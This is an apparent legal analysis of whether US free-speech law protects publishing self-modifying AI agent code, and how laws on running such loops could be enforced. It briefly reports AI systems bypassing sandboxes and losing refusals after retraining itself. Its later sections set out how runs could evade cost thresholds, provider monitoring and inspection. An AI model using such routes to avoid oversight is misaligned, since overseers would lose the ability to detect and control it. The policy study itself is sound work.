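Judge Fletcher's appeals court opinion in *Bernstein* was withdrawn, and the trial-court rulings concerned rules that no longer exist. People still often cite *Bernstein* as the case that established that code is speech. A developer in California who publishes a self-modifying agent could quote Fletcher's opinion, but a judge there would be free to disagree with it.

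### Junger and the capacity to carry ideas

Junger's case produced a ruling that still stands. He taught at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs he had written to show how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that export controls covered four of the five programs he had submitted. It said he could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but would need a licence to export the electronic version of the book if it contained controlled software.

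The trial judge ruled for the government, reasoning that the functional side of source code outweighs its expressive side. The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) observed that the government did not dispute that programmers and scholars can use encryption source code to convey ideas. He wrote that for people who know the programming language, source code is the most efficient and precise way to convey those ideas. He compared it to a musical score, which most of the public can't read but musicians use to communicate.

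Martin left the question of what code does to a later stage, when a court weighs the government's reasons for the restriction under intermediate scrutiny. He held that source code is "protected by the First Amendment", but in the terms used here he decided only that it is covered, because he sent the case back without ruling on whether the export rules could stand.

Under *Junger*, a publisher of source code does not need witnesses to show that anyone reads it, because the code's capacity to convey ideas about programming is enough. Martin limited his conclusion to source code, even though he described object code in his introduction and the export controls applied to both.

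### The New Jersey ruling and the need for evidence

Krause rejected that approach in February 2026, in the case about files for 3D-printed guns. She agreed that the First Amendment can cover code but held that a court can't assume it does, because code is inherently functional. The person invoking the First Amendment has to show that the particular use of the code burdened by the law communicates ideas. She listed five things for a court to consider:

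- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it in context, including how its writer or user interacts with it
- who is communicating through it and with whom, whether that is one person with another or a person with a machine
- the purpose for which the code operates, which may be to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what the code communicates, if anything

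Krause did not say how a court should weigh these factors, and she did not have to apply them in full because the plaintiffs lost on their pleadings. Their complaint listed file formats without explaining which files were ready for a printer, what information the files held or how people used them. Some files were plain text about federal gun laws, and New Jersey's statute does not restrict such text. The complaint stated that the files were important technical, scientific, artistic and political expression, and that every file had these values "in the abstract".

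The trial judge had offered the plaintiffs a chance to add facts, and they declined. Krause therefore affirmed the dismissal without deciding whether files for printing guns are speech. Her opinion gives no example of code that would pass the test, so it is hard to predict how demanding the test will be.

The Supreme Court may hear the case. The full appeals court refused a rehearing in April, and Defense Distributed petitioned the Supreme Court on 10 August. In September, New Jersey waived its right to respond, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's docket for No. 26-184, *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The justices were due to consider the petition on 9 October, but on 24 September the Court requested a response. New Jersey filed a brief in opposition on 25 November. At the start of December, the docket showed no new date for considering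 the petition.

The Court customarily does not take a case until the other side has had a chance to respond, so its request for a response suggests that at least one justice was interested. Most petitions that get this far still fail. The conflict between *Junger* and Krause's ruling is the kind the Court takes cases to resolve, but this case may not be a good one for resolving it because the plaintiffs declined to describe their own files. If the Court refuses the petition, Krause's test will remain binding in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, but the refusal will not mean that the justices agree with her.

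For now, a publisher's position depends partly on which court hears the case. Defense Distributed first sued in Texas in 2018, and in the appeal that Krause decided, it was still trying to move its case back there.

### How much the capacity to communicate should count

Krause's main objection to *Junger* is that too much conduct would count as speech if a capacity to communicate were enough. She uses two examples from Orin Kerr, a law professor who criticised the early code rulings in a 2000 article. The First Amendment doesn't protect robbing a bank or kicking someone in the shins, even though the robbery is a very instructive way to teach someone how to rob a bank and the kick is an excellent way to communicate what a kick in the shins is.

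Kerr's examples fit running code better than publishing it. A bank robber has already done the harm by the time anyone learns from the robbery. Uploading a self-modifying agent only makes a procedure available, and nothing further happens until another person installs the program, connects a model and starts it. This is closer to publishing a manual for bank robbers, and the First Amendment generally covers manuals, though a particular manual may be unprotected.

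The usual answer is that a reader has to understand a manual and carry out its instructions, while a user can run a program without reading any of it. In this respect the repository is like a machine that anyone can take home and switch on. Krause makes a similar point about Martin's musical score. She argues that playing and composing music are always expressive, so a score has no purely functional use, whereas code can make a computer do something that expresses nothing.

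She also compares code to aeronautical charts. In an earlier case about a book on wild mushrooms, the Ninth Circuit treated the book as expression but likened a chart to a compass, a technical product that pilots rely on. A lot of agent code is like the chart, because most people who download a coding assistant want working software and won't study how it works. A research repository has more readers who dispute the ideas in its code.

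Some of Krause's other examples are less convincing. She points out that laws against distributing viruses and ransomware do not automatically violate the Constitution, and that the First Amendment does not absolutely protect anyone from liability for defective code. Martin's position is consistent with both points, because he explicitly accepted that the government could justify such laws. A court could find that a virus's source code is covered by the First Amendment and still uphold a ban on distributing it.

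A better argument for narrow coverage is that so many products contain software. Krause mentions self-driving cars, search engines and home appliances. If free-speech protection covered publishing or supplying any source code, a company could use it to challenge an ordinary product-safety rule, and judges would have to review many regulations that have nothing to do with ideas.

Narrow coverage also has a drawback, mainly for people with few resources. A university laboratory can use a paper, citations and testimony from colleagues to prove that its code communicates ideas. A hobbyist may have only a short readme file and some comments from strangers. If that evidence isn't enough, a legislature could ban the hobbyist's repository without giving a court any serious justification, even if its real objection is to people learning how self-modification works. *Junger* handles this risk better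 than Krause's test because it requires the government to justify any restriction on publishing source code, although Krause's test works better for software that nobody reads.

### The tests applied to an agent repository

Suppose a research group publishes a repository for a self-modifying agent, along with a paper about the results. The repository contains Python source code, prompts, some compiled files, and the versions the agent wrote during a run. Neither Martin nor Krause considered anything like this, so the verdicts in the table are predictions. The last row covers a group that also publishes model weights, which most of these projects don't do.

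| Part of the repository | Under *Junger* | Under Krause's test |
|---|---|---|
| Python source code with a paper | Covered | Very likely covered |
| The same source code with no paper or explanation | Covered | Uncertain |
| Prompts in plain English | Almost certainly covered | Probably covered |
| Compiled files | Undecided | Probably not covered without special evidence |
| Code the agent wrote, which the group selected and explained | Probably covered | Probably covered |
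| Code the agent wrote and uploaded, which nobody has read | Arguable | Probably not covered |
| Model weights | Undecided | Probably not covered without special evidence |

The paper makes the Python source code easy to classify as speech. Researchers read the code to see exactly how a loop chooses a parent or decides which versions to keep, and they need it to check the published results. These uses resemble the one that persuaded Fletcher. A complaint could describe them file by file, a level of detail Krause found missing from the gun case.

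Python also weakens the distinction between source code and object code. Krause repeats the traditional account, in which a computer can't use source code until someone has compiled it. With Python, the user runs the readable file and the conversion happens automatically. The same file explains the method and carries it out, so the fact that it is source code is weaker evidence of its purpose than it was in Bernstein's day. A prosecutor would still have trouble showing that the file is *purely* functional, the category Krause excludes.

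Without a paper, much would depend on the comments in the code, the documentation and any public discussion. A page where other developers argue about the design would be useful evidence, but a large number of downloads would not, because people who only want to run the program also download it.

**Prompts.** A prompt that tells a model to read a failure log and propose one improvement is ordinary English. It would be odd if *Junger* covered Python, which most people can't read, but not a paragraph that anyone can read. Krause's test complicates this, because the prompt goes first to a model and is meant to make the model act. Sending a prompt privately to a model is mostly operating a machine, but publishing the same prompt in a research repository also shows other people how to write one, and version A would restrict the publishing.

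The publisher's speech claim is weakest for the compiled files. Fletcher left open whether object code is protected, and Martin's holding did not extend to it. But in *Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated both source and object code as covered when programmers use them to communicate with each other. Under Krause's test, the group would need evidence that someone learns something from the compiled files, which is unlikely to exist when the readable source is in the next folder.

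An agent has no free-speech rights of its own, so when an agent writes code, the speaker has to be the person who publishes it. *Junger* creates little difficulty here, because Martin's reasoning was about what source code can convey to programmers, and agent-written Python can convey as much as any other. But he and Fletcher were both dealing with code that a person had written to express their own ideas, and a government lawyer would argue that both judges' reasoning assumes a human author.

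Under Krause's test, the answer depends on what the publisher does with the code. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes edits that the system's agents made, such as adding a tool for viewing part of a file, and presents them as findings. A researcher who publishes those edits so that others can check the findings is communicating with other researchers, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. The argument is weaker for a complete archive of versions that nobody has examined, and weakest when a script uploads every version that passes the tests.

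The publisher might argue that selecting the versions is itself expressive, as an editor's choice of articles is. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned similarly about social media platforms that select and arrange their users' posts. But those posts were already somebody's speech. Choosing among pieces of machine-written code is less clearly an editorial act, especially when the choice is just to keep whatever scores highest on a benchmark.

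Model weights are even harder to read than object code. Nobody can learn an idea from billions of numbers the way a programmer learns one from Python, and nearly everyone who downloads weights wants to run the model. This is a strong argument that weights are functional. However, some researchers study weights to find out how models work, so a publisher could try to show an expressive use, and a rule that weights are never speech would be hard to reconcile with Krause's insistence on context. The question matters less for self-modifying agents than for other AI systems, because most of the published loops don't change the weights.

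A ban that keeps the loop from the public has to include the readable source code. That code is the part most likely to be covered by the First Amendment under either test, so the government should expect to have to justify the ban. If the ban applied only to the parts that are probably not covered, which are compiled files, unread archives and perhaps weights, anyone could still download the Python source and run the loop.

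## Testing a ban on publication against the First Amendment

If the First Amendment covers an agent's source code, the government has to justify version A of the sample clause, the ban on publishing. How much justification a court demands depends mostly on why the law restricts the code.

A law that restricts speech because of its subject or message faces strict scrutiny. The government must prove a compelling interest and show that no less restrictive measure would serve it, and most laws fail this test. A law that burdens speech only as a side effect faces intermediate scrutiny, which comes from *United States v. O'Brien*, the 1968 draft-card case. The government then needs a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires. O'Brien lost because the government wanted draft cards kept intact so that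 the draft would run smoothly, regardless of the message he sent by burning his.

### The DVD case

The leading application of this test to software is *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. Eric Corley, who published a magazine and website for hackers, posted DeCSS, a program that removed CSS, the encryption film studios put on DVDs. Users could then play a disc without a licensed player, copy the film and send it to others. The studios sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans trafficking in tools that get around such protection. After a trial, Judge Kaplan barred Corley's side from posting DeCSS or knowingly linking to sites that offered it.

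The Second Circuit (2001) upheld both orders. It accepted that programmers can learn from reading DeCSS, but found that the law applied to the program "solely because of its capacity to instruct a computer to decrypt CSS". The law would have applied even if nobody could read the code. That made it content-neutral, as a ban on skeleton keys would be even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

The judges also rejected Corley's comparison of code to a blueprint or a recipe, because a program may need only a click to take effect.

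Applying intermediate scrutiny, the court found a substantial interest in preventing unauthorised access to films. Congress could have chosen to punish only the people who gained that access, but the court held that a content-neutral law need not use the least restrictive means. Corley also had not suggested a way to share the ideas in DeCSS without making a working copy available worldwide.

The order on links raised a harder question. Kaplan worried that site owners would stop linking to useful pages for fear that DeCSS was somewhere on them. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that a person knew the program was on the linked site, knew that offering it was illegal, and made or kept the link to spread it. The Second Circuit did not decide whether the Constitution requires a test that strict, but it rejected Corley's argument that the studios also had to prove an intent to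 cause harm. Version A does not define "publish", so a court would have to decide whether a researcher who links to the Darwin Gödel Machine's repository from a paper has published it.

### Whether version A targets function or content

A government lawyer would argue, in the terms that won *Corley*, that version A applies to software because of what it does on a computer, and would apply equally to a loop that no human could read. That argument would probably secure intermediate scrutiny for the Python code, but it has weak points.

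In deciding whether a ban targets the code's function or its content, courts treat the legislature's purpose as the controlling consideration. A ban meant to stop people from running self-improvement loops is aimed at function, but one meant to stop other developers from learning how to build better loops is aimed at content, because the feared harm comes from people understanding the code. People who worry about self-improving AI often worry about both, and a defence lawyer would search the legislative record for statements about keeping the method secret.

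Prompts are another difficulty because their function is hard to separate from their content. A prompt works because of what its words mean, whereas in DeCSS the judges could separate the instructions to the machine from the information a programmer might get by reading them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that favours restricting dangerous AI, acknowledges a similar problem with safety tests for language models, whose output is text even when software then converts it into actions.

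The defence would also rely on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and argued that it was regulating treatment, with only an incidental effect on speech. Eight justices rejected this argument for a counsellor who only talks to her clients. They found that the law allowed her to express some views and forbade others, and that the state could not turn her words into conduct by calling them a treatment. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, reads the decision as ending attempts to relabel online speech as conduct.

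That reading probably goes too far for software. The counsellor only talked, while a repository also contains a program that runs, and version A does not favour any viewpoint. The official summary of *Chiles* still recognises two kinds of law that burden speech incidentally: those that restrict speech because it is integrally related to unlawful conduct, and those that restrict expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content. *Corley* fits the second description fairly well. The first does not support version A on its own, because running a self-modifying agent is lawful. A legislature that also enacted version B, the ban on running, would have a better argument for version A.

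### When a ban becomes a prior restraint

Version A punishes people after they publish and doesn't require anyone to ask permission first, so it is probably not a prior restraint. Mark and Scher define the classic form of prior restraint broadly enough to include a ban by statute, but the Supreme Court definition they quote covers orders by courts and officials that forbid a communication in advance.

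A prosecution may come too late, because anyone who wants the repository can have copied it by the time of a trial. A prosecutor who learns of a planned release would therefore ask a judge to block it first. The best-known order of that kind, from 1979, stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The government had to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, a standard from Justice Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, which the government had lost. A federal trial judge in Wisconsin decided that publishing the hydrogen bomb article met the standard. No higher court ruled on the order, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject.

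Nobody in the hydrogen bomb case doubted what the weapon could do. A government that wanted to block a self-modifying agent would have benchmark scores and researchers' warnings, which are weak evidence of immediate damage. Mark and Scher concede that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, "even existential ones". They also wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet demonstrated its destructiveness. A government would now cite any incidents since then, but it would have to connect them to the particular repository.

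A legislature could instead require a licence to publish. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required procedural safeguards when a state board reviewed films before cinemas could show them. According to Mark and Scher, courts now require licensing schemes to provide clear standards for approval, prompt decisions and access to judicial review, and the government must justify each refusal. A content-neutral permit system, such as one for events in a park, does not need all of these safeguards.

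Registration may be easier to defend than approval. In *Vartuli*, the Second Circuit allowed regulators to require registration from the sellers of Recurrence, a program that told users when to buy and sell currency futures. The sellers told customers to follow its signals "with no second-guessing", and the court found no protected speech in software sold for mechanical use. A hobbyist who tells people to start the agent and leave it alone describes it similarly, though source code that other programmers read differs from software sold for mechanical use.

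Prompt licensing decisions would be the hardest safeguard to provide for a repository. An active project may publish several changes a day, and a self-improvement loop adds more. If every change needs a licence, no office could keep up. If one licence covers the whole project, a maintainer can get approval for a harmless coding assistant and add the loop afterwards.

### Evidence of harm and narrower means

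Even under intermediate scrutiny, a government needs evidence as well as an important goal. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a dispute about cable television, the leading opinion required it to show that the harms are real rather than conjectural and that the law will in fact reduce them. Mark and Scher expect preventing AI risks to count as an important interest because courts have accepted less dramatic ones, including highway safety. They take that example from *Craig v. Boren* (1976), an equal-protection case in which the Supreme Court accepted the interest but struck down the law because the statistics did little to connect it with safer roads. Version A could likewise fail if the government has too little evidence that it would reduce AI risks.

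The government's best evidence is the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains on real programming problems, which showed that a scaffold matters. Skill at repairing software is also useful for attacking it. The government could also cite the sandbox bypasses that STOP's developers recorded, and Irregular's system, which lost its refusal when it retrained itself.

None of this shows that a hobbyist's published loop has hurt anyone. The Darwin team found no malicious behaviour in its agents, and Irregular's system changed model weights, which version A doesn't mention. The government also has to show what publication adds to the danger. Commercial coding assistants, which version A doesn't restrict, can already edit their own scaffolds. If a hobbyist's loop performs no better than an assistant anyone can subscribe to, it is hard to say what the ban prevents.

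A court might demand less proof if the government invoked national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting foreign terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful dispute resolution, without evidence that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher argue from this that future harms can justify restrictions on AI releases, though they think some courts will find loss of control too abstract and that help with biological weapons is a better comparison. But the ruling did not restrict independent advocacy. It concerned support coordinated with designated groups, whereas a hobbyist who uploads code for strangers does not coordinate with anyone.

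A ban on publication is also harder to defend if narrower laws are available. *Decoding First Amendment Coverage of Computer Source Code* (Roig 2013) quotes a complaint that regulators restrict code as a dangerous tool when they could rely on laws against the harmful activity. Here a court could point to laws against breaking into computers, or to a rule about running agents outside a sandbox. The Second Circuit dismissed a similar argument in *Corley*, but the Supreme Court has since made intermediate scrutiny tougher. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), it struck down a Massachusetts law that kept protesters away from abortion clinics, partly because the state had not seriously tried the less intrusive tools it already had. Under that decision, a legislature would have trouble defending a publication ban if it had not first tried to regulate dangerous uses.

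A law could let people publish loops only if the code includes a sandbox or an approval prompt that is on by default. This seems narrower than a ban, but it is not automatically safer from a constitutional challenge. Silva (2026), in *Expressive Software Development*, argues that choosing and assembling software components may be editorial speech, like a newspaper's choice of articles. If so, requiring developers to include government-approved code could be compelled speech, which in Silva's reading of recent Supreme Court decisions no government interest can justify. Silva presents this as an emerging argument, and courts do not have to accept it.

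The litigation record favours the government. Silva quotes law professor Kyle Langvardt, who wrote in 2023 that the government had never failed intermediate scrutiny in a code case where the burden on speech was incidental. Mark and Scher add the example of an engineer charged with unlawfully exporting software that simulated a nuclear reactor. The engineer argued that code is speech, but the court did not dismiss the charge on that ground.

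However, many of those cases involved tools for getting around copy protection, where using the code led directly to the harm. Kaplan reasoned that some people who have a program like DeCSS will certainly use it, and its basic function was to bypass protection that the studios were entitled to use. By contrast, most people who run a self-modifying agent will get a somewhat better coding agent. The clause also covers package managers that update themselves, which have nothing to do with the danger, so it burdens more speech than necessary.

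As written, version A would probably be struck down even under intermediate scrutiny. A ban would have the best chance of surviving if it covered only loops that call an AI model and if Congress passed it after a documented attack in which a published loop made a measurable difference. A court that follows *Corley* could then decide that publishing the code gives everyone the means to repeat the attack, and that punishing attackers one at a time is not enough. If the same court applied strict scrutiny because of the prompts or the legislative record, even evidence of such an attack might not be enough, since the government would have to show that no narrower law would work as well.

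### Publishing as help with a crime

A government could avoid much of this argument by punishing publication as aiding a crime, but it would have to prove intent. *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), which overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader, protects advocacy of crime unless the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A typical research repository meets none of these conditions, because it usually advocates nothing and its code may go unused for months.

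Detailed instructions can lose protection more easily than abstract advocacy. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. To get a quick ruling, the publisher conceded, for that motion only, that it had known and intended that criminals would use the book. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the suit go ahead because *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy, whereas the manual gave practical help. The court also warned that the First Amendment might bar liability where a publisher merely foresees or knows that someone could misuse the information.

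In other cases that the Second Circuit lists in *Corley*, courts refused to protect instructions for evading taxes and for building an explosive device, but protected a magazine's description of a dangerous sex act.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's publishers could not be convicted on this basis, because they released the code for research and ran it in a sandbox. Their warning that a loop could introduce vulnerabilities proves that they foresaw misuse or accidents, but the *Rice* judges suggested that foresight may not be enough. If it were enough, researchers could reduce their legal risk by leaving such warnings out, which would be a bad result. A person who posts a loop on a criminal forum and explains how to use it for break-ins is in a much weaker position, and it makes little difference whether the help is in Python or English.

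### When one state passes the law

A state that enacted version A would also have to deal with publishers who live elsewhere. New Jersey's law on printable guns covers only files distributed "to a person in New Jersey". As Krause recounts, Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and refuses its files to people in the state who have no federal firearms licence. The company had argued in the trial court that the law violated the Commerce Clause, which limits state interference with trade between states, but it did not pursue that claim on appeal, so Krause did not decide it.

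The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it declined to presume that a state law is invalid because it has effects in other states. A law that directly controls transactions between two outsiders is still vulnerable, and version A's "No person shall publish" has no geographical limit. Copying New Jersey's wording would help in court but would leave a practical problem. A company with its own website can screen visitors, but a hobbyist with a public GitHub repository can't exclude one state's residents and would have to remove the code for everyone or risk prosecution. A judge might count that burden against a state law, though not against a federal one.

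### A narrower clause

The following redraft uses the definition that classified all eight test programs correctly and adds the intent that *Rice* suggests:

> No person shall publish software that calls an AI model to change its own code or a copy of that code, and keeps the changed code for later tasks without a person's approval, (1) intending that someone use the software to commit a computer crime, or (2) knowing that a particular recipient plans to do so.

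A state law would add the words "to a person in this State". Federal law already has a similar offence for people who teach others to make explosives. It applies only if they intend someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence, or know that a particular recipient plans to.

The redraft needs no licence and leaves package managers alone. It also no longer depends on proof that self-modifying code is dangerous in general, because the prosecution has to prove a criminal purpose in each case. It would still punish a person whose code nobody ever used, which ordinary liability for aiding a crime does not usually do. The price is that most publishers fall outside it:

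| What someone publishes | Version A | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| A self-improvement loop with a research paper | Forbidden | Allowed |
| The same loop as a hobby project, with a warning about misuse | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A loop that a stranger later uses in an attack the publisher did not intend | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A loop posted to help members of a forum break into computers | Forbidden | Forbidden |
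| Only the improved scaffold, posted for the same criminal purpose | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

Neither version covers the case in the last row, because the improved scaffold need not contain the loop. A drafter could close this gap by covering any software that someone publishes with criminal intent, but the law would then no longer be about self-modification.

The larger loss is in the first three rows. The developers' warnings mostly concern accidents, which a clause that depends on criminal intent does not address. Criminals could also easily get the code by downloading a loop that someone else had lawfully published for research.

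## Regulating the running of agents instead of the publishing of code

Version B of the sample clause lets anyone publish, read and download a self-improvement loop, but makes it an offence to run one without approving each change. Unlike version A, it also covers a company that runs a loop privately and publishes nothing.

A law on running agents is easier to define in one respect, because it can be based on what a program did on a particular machine. A publication ban has to be based on what the software is designed to do, since nobody knows what a stranger will do with it. A law on running could then cover someone who points a general coding assistant at the assistant's own repository and lets it apply its edits, even though the assistant wasn't designed to modify itself.

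Package managers become a bigger problem if the law regulates running self-modifying code instead of publishing it, because the law would then threaten everyone whose computer updates itself overnight, not just the few people who maintain package managers. A law on running code therefore needs the narrower definition, which covers only software that calls an AI model to change itself.

### Why courts treat running a program as conduct

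The best authority is the Second Circuit's *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Anthony Vartuli* (2000), which concerned Recurrence, a program that signalled when to trade currency futures. The company selling it had taken in more than $4 million from sales but had never registered as a commodity trading adviser, although federal law required it to. The company's owner argued that Recurrence was speech and that compulsory registration was a prior restraint.

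Judge Sack rejected the argument because the company sold the program for mechanical use. In his view, the language on the screen worked "as though it were an audible command to a machine". He saw no constitutional difference between Recurrence and a system whose signals triggered trades electronically. One of the three judges agreed only with the result, because he thought the court should have avoided the constitutional question.

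This reasoning fits an agent loop better than it fit Recurrence. A Recurrence customer had to read the signal and call a broker, whereas in an agent loop the scaffold carries out the model's commands with no person in between.

Sack limited the ruling, however. He accepted that some customers probably used Recurrence only as a source of information, and that its messages to them may have been protected speech. He also sent the injunction back to the trial judge, because it would have required the company to register even to publish the program as academic commentary on the markets. The government could therefore regulate Recurrence as an automatic trading system, but needed a much stronger justification to restrict its publication as commentary.

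The same agency lost a separate case over its attempt to license publishers of websites, software, books and newsletters about the futures markets. The Institute for Justice, which represented the publishers, describes the case in *CFTC Challenge*.

*Vartuli* was still a case about a seller, and nobody prosecuted a customer for running Recurrence. The case usually cited on releasing a program is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. On 2 November 1988 he released it from a computer at MIT to disguise its origin.

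Morris had tried to limit the worm. It checked whether each computer already had a copy, and after a positive response it copied itself again only one time in seven. He underestimated how often the worm would make this check, and computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research facilities. Dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, then punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and so caused a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that the government also had to prove he intended the damage. The court held that "intentionally" applied only to the access, and upheld his conviction. The trial judge had sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

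The appeal concerned only the wording of the statute, so the court did not rule on free speech. Congress has since rewritten the provision, but the Act still punishes intentional unauthorised access that causes damage and loss, even if the person did not intend the damage.

The Act doesn't stop anyone from running a self-modifying agent on their own computer, because they have authorised the access themselves. If the agent then breaks into someone else's computer, a prosecutor will find intent harder to prove than it was in *Morris*. Morris designed his worm to enter computers where he had no account, whereas a hobbyist who asked only for better test scores can deny intending any such access. Version B would fill that gap by making the run itself an offence.

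### Five rules for a run

A legislature that wants to regulate running has several options besides version B's approval rule.

| Rule | Who must comply | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the loop | Everyone, including research groups | Whether a program changed its own code and kept the change |
| Require human approval of each change | Whoever runs the loop | A record linking each change to a person's decision |
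| Require isolation and logs | Whoever runs the loop | Sandbox settings, network rules, time limits and the log of changes |
| License large runs | Anyone above a threshold, and perhaps their cloud and model providers | The licence, and bills or computing records |
| Punish only resulting harm | Anyone whose run causes damage | Nothing in advance; investigators reconstruct the run afterwards |

A complete ban would be the simplest rule to state, but it would stop cautious researchers along with careless ones. It would end, for example, preliminary work by Zhang and colleagues on using the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things as fact.

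The approval rule would take little effort to follow. The Darwin run made 80 edits in about two weeks, fewer than six a day. It is less certain that approval would achieve much, because a person can press "yes" without reading the code, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make the code harder to understand.

The rule on isolation and logs is closest to what careful researchers already do. Besides the sandboxes and time limits, the Darwin team restricted the agents' network access and kept a full record of code changes and test results so it could undo a change or examine it later. An inspector could check all of these measures.

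An agent that uses a commercial model can't be completely isolated, because every step requires a call to the provider's servers. An inspector would have to check that the sandbox allowed those calls and no other connections. An agent with a downloaded model can run with no network connection at all, which makes it safer in this respect but much harder for outsiders to notice.

Punishing only harm burdens research the least, and much of the criminal law for it already exists, but it takes effect only after someone has suffered damage. Victims' claims for compensation are separate from these criminal and regulatory rules.

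### What a run costs

A licence for large runs depends on a threshold, and the published costs vary enormously. Zhang and colleagues put one Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench at about $22,000, or roughly $275 for each edit. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), which describes a competing method, gives lower estimates for a full run of either system with newer Claude models. Suppose that a law required a licence for any run costing more than $10,000:

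| Run | Approximate cost | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench, original run | $22,000 | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine or Group-Evolving Agents on SWE-bench, newer models | $13,000 | Yes |
| The same two systems on Polyglot | $1,500 | No |
| Mendel Gödel Machine on Polyglot, if run on rented processors | $1,000 | No |
| Gödel Agent, 30 changes across four test sets | $15 | No |

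The table's figure for the Mendel Gödel Machine is a rough calculation based on eight processors running for about 40 hours, or 320 processor-hours, at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour.

Most of the money goes to testing, so a user can cut the bill by testing less or using a cheaper model. *Group-Evolving Agents* estimates that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and $120 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A user could also stop at $9,000, save the archive of versions and continue from another account. A threshold low enough to prevent these workarounds would also cover many ordinary software companies.

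A licence would still cover the most expensive experiments, but expense is only weakly linked to danger. *Gödel Agent*, for example, rewrites its own running code for about 50 cents a change.

### What providers can see

A company that supplies a commercial model handles every prompt and answer and knows which account is paying. It could still fail to recognise a self-improvement loop, because most of the loop's traffic is ordinary programming exercises. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, one type of run on Polyglot involves 9,280 test attempts and tries out only 120 edits. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) reports that the sessions in which the agent updated itself accounted for less than 10% of the cost of evolution.

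The Darwin Gödel Machine gives its agent each proposed change as a problem statement, like any other coding task, so the provider sees an ordinary request for a new feature in a Python project. The provider could search for prompts copied from the published repository, but users can reword them.

A run can also use more than one provider. When the Darwin team ran its system on Polyglot, Anthropic's Claude wrote the edits and OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the exercises, so neither company's records would cover the whole loop.

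A cloud company knows the customer, the type of machine rented, the hours of use and the volume of network traffic. Unless it inspects the machine's contents, it would have trouble telling an agent loop from other heavy computing.

With an open-weight model, there may be no outside company involved. Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on their own data-centre hardware, which is far more powerful than a home computer, but the model could also run on a home computer with an expensive gaming graphics card. Its roughly 35 billion weights would fit on the card if compressed to four bits each, a common level, because they would then take up about 17.5 gigabytes. The run would take much longer than 40 hours on such a machine, and compression might make the model less accurate.

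Nobody outside the home would see such a run. A graphics card that draws 500 watts day and night uses 360 kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month, and an electric heater could easily use as much.

### Searching a home

Police would then need some other reason to look. The Fourth Amendment normally requires a warrant to search a home, and a judge can issue one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime there. Version B makes it legal to download a loop, so a download record is very weak evidence of a crime. A forum post in which the suspect boasted of running the loop unattended for a month would be much better evidence.

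The law also limits how investigators can gather evidence from outside a house. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a heat-sensing camera at a house to detect lamps for growing cannabis. The Supreme Court held that this was itself a search and required a warrant.

Provider records are easier to get. A subpoena is usually enough for billing data. The full text of someone's prompts is more sensitive. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) required a warrant for a person's phone-location history, so a careful prosecutor would get a warrant for the prompts too.

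Routine inspections could enforce isolation rules before anything goes wrong, but they also need legal authority. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that a housing inspector needs a warrant if the resident refuses entry. The inspector can get one without evidence of a violation in that particular home if the inspection follows reasonable general standards, such as the age of the buildings. A city can therefore check every old building on a street for faulty wiring. But hardly any homes contain a self-modifying agent, so a judge would probably not allow inspectors to search thousands of computers to find one. A licensing scheme would give inspectors the addresses of people who had applied, but not of people who ran agents without applying.

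### Proving that nobody approved a change

Even if police lawfully seize a computer and can read its disk, version B requires the prosecution to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a change lacked human approval.

The best evidence that no person approved the edits would be a setting that turned off the approval prompt, or a script that answered "yes" automatically. The times of the edits are weaker evidence. The Mendel Gödel Machine made 24 edits in about 40 hours, a pace that a person could keep up with while awake. Several edits at four in the morning would look suspicious, but some programmers work at night. The defendant also controls the files and could have altered or deleted the logs before the search.

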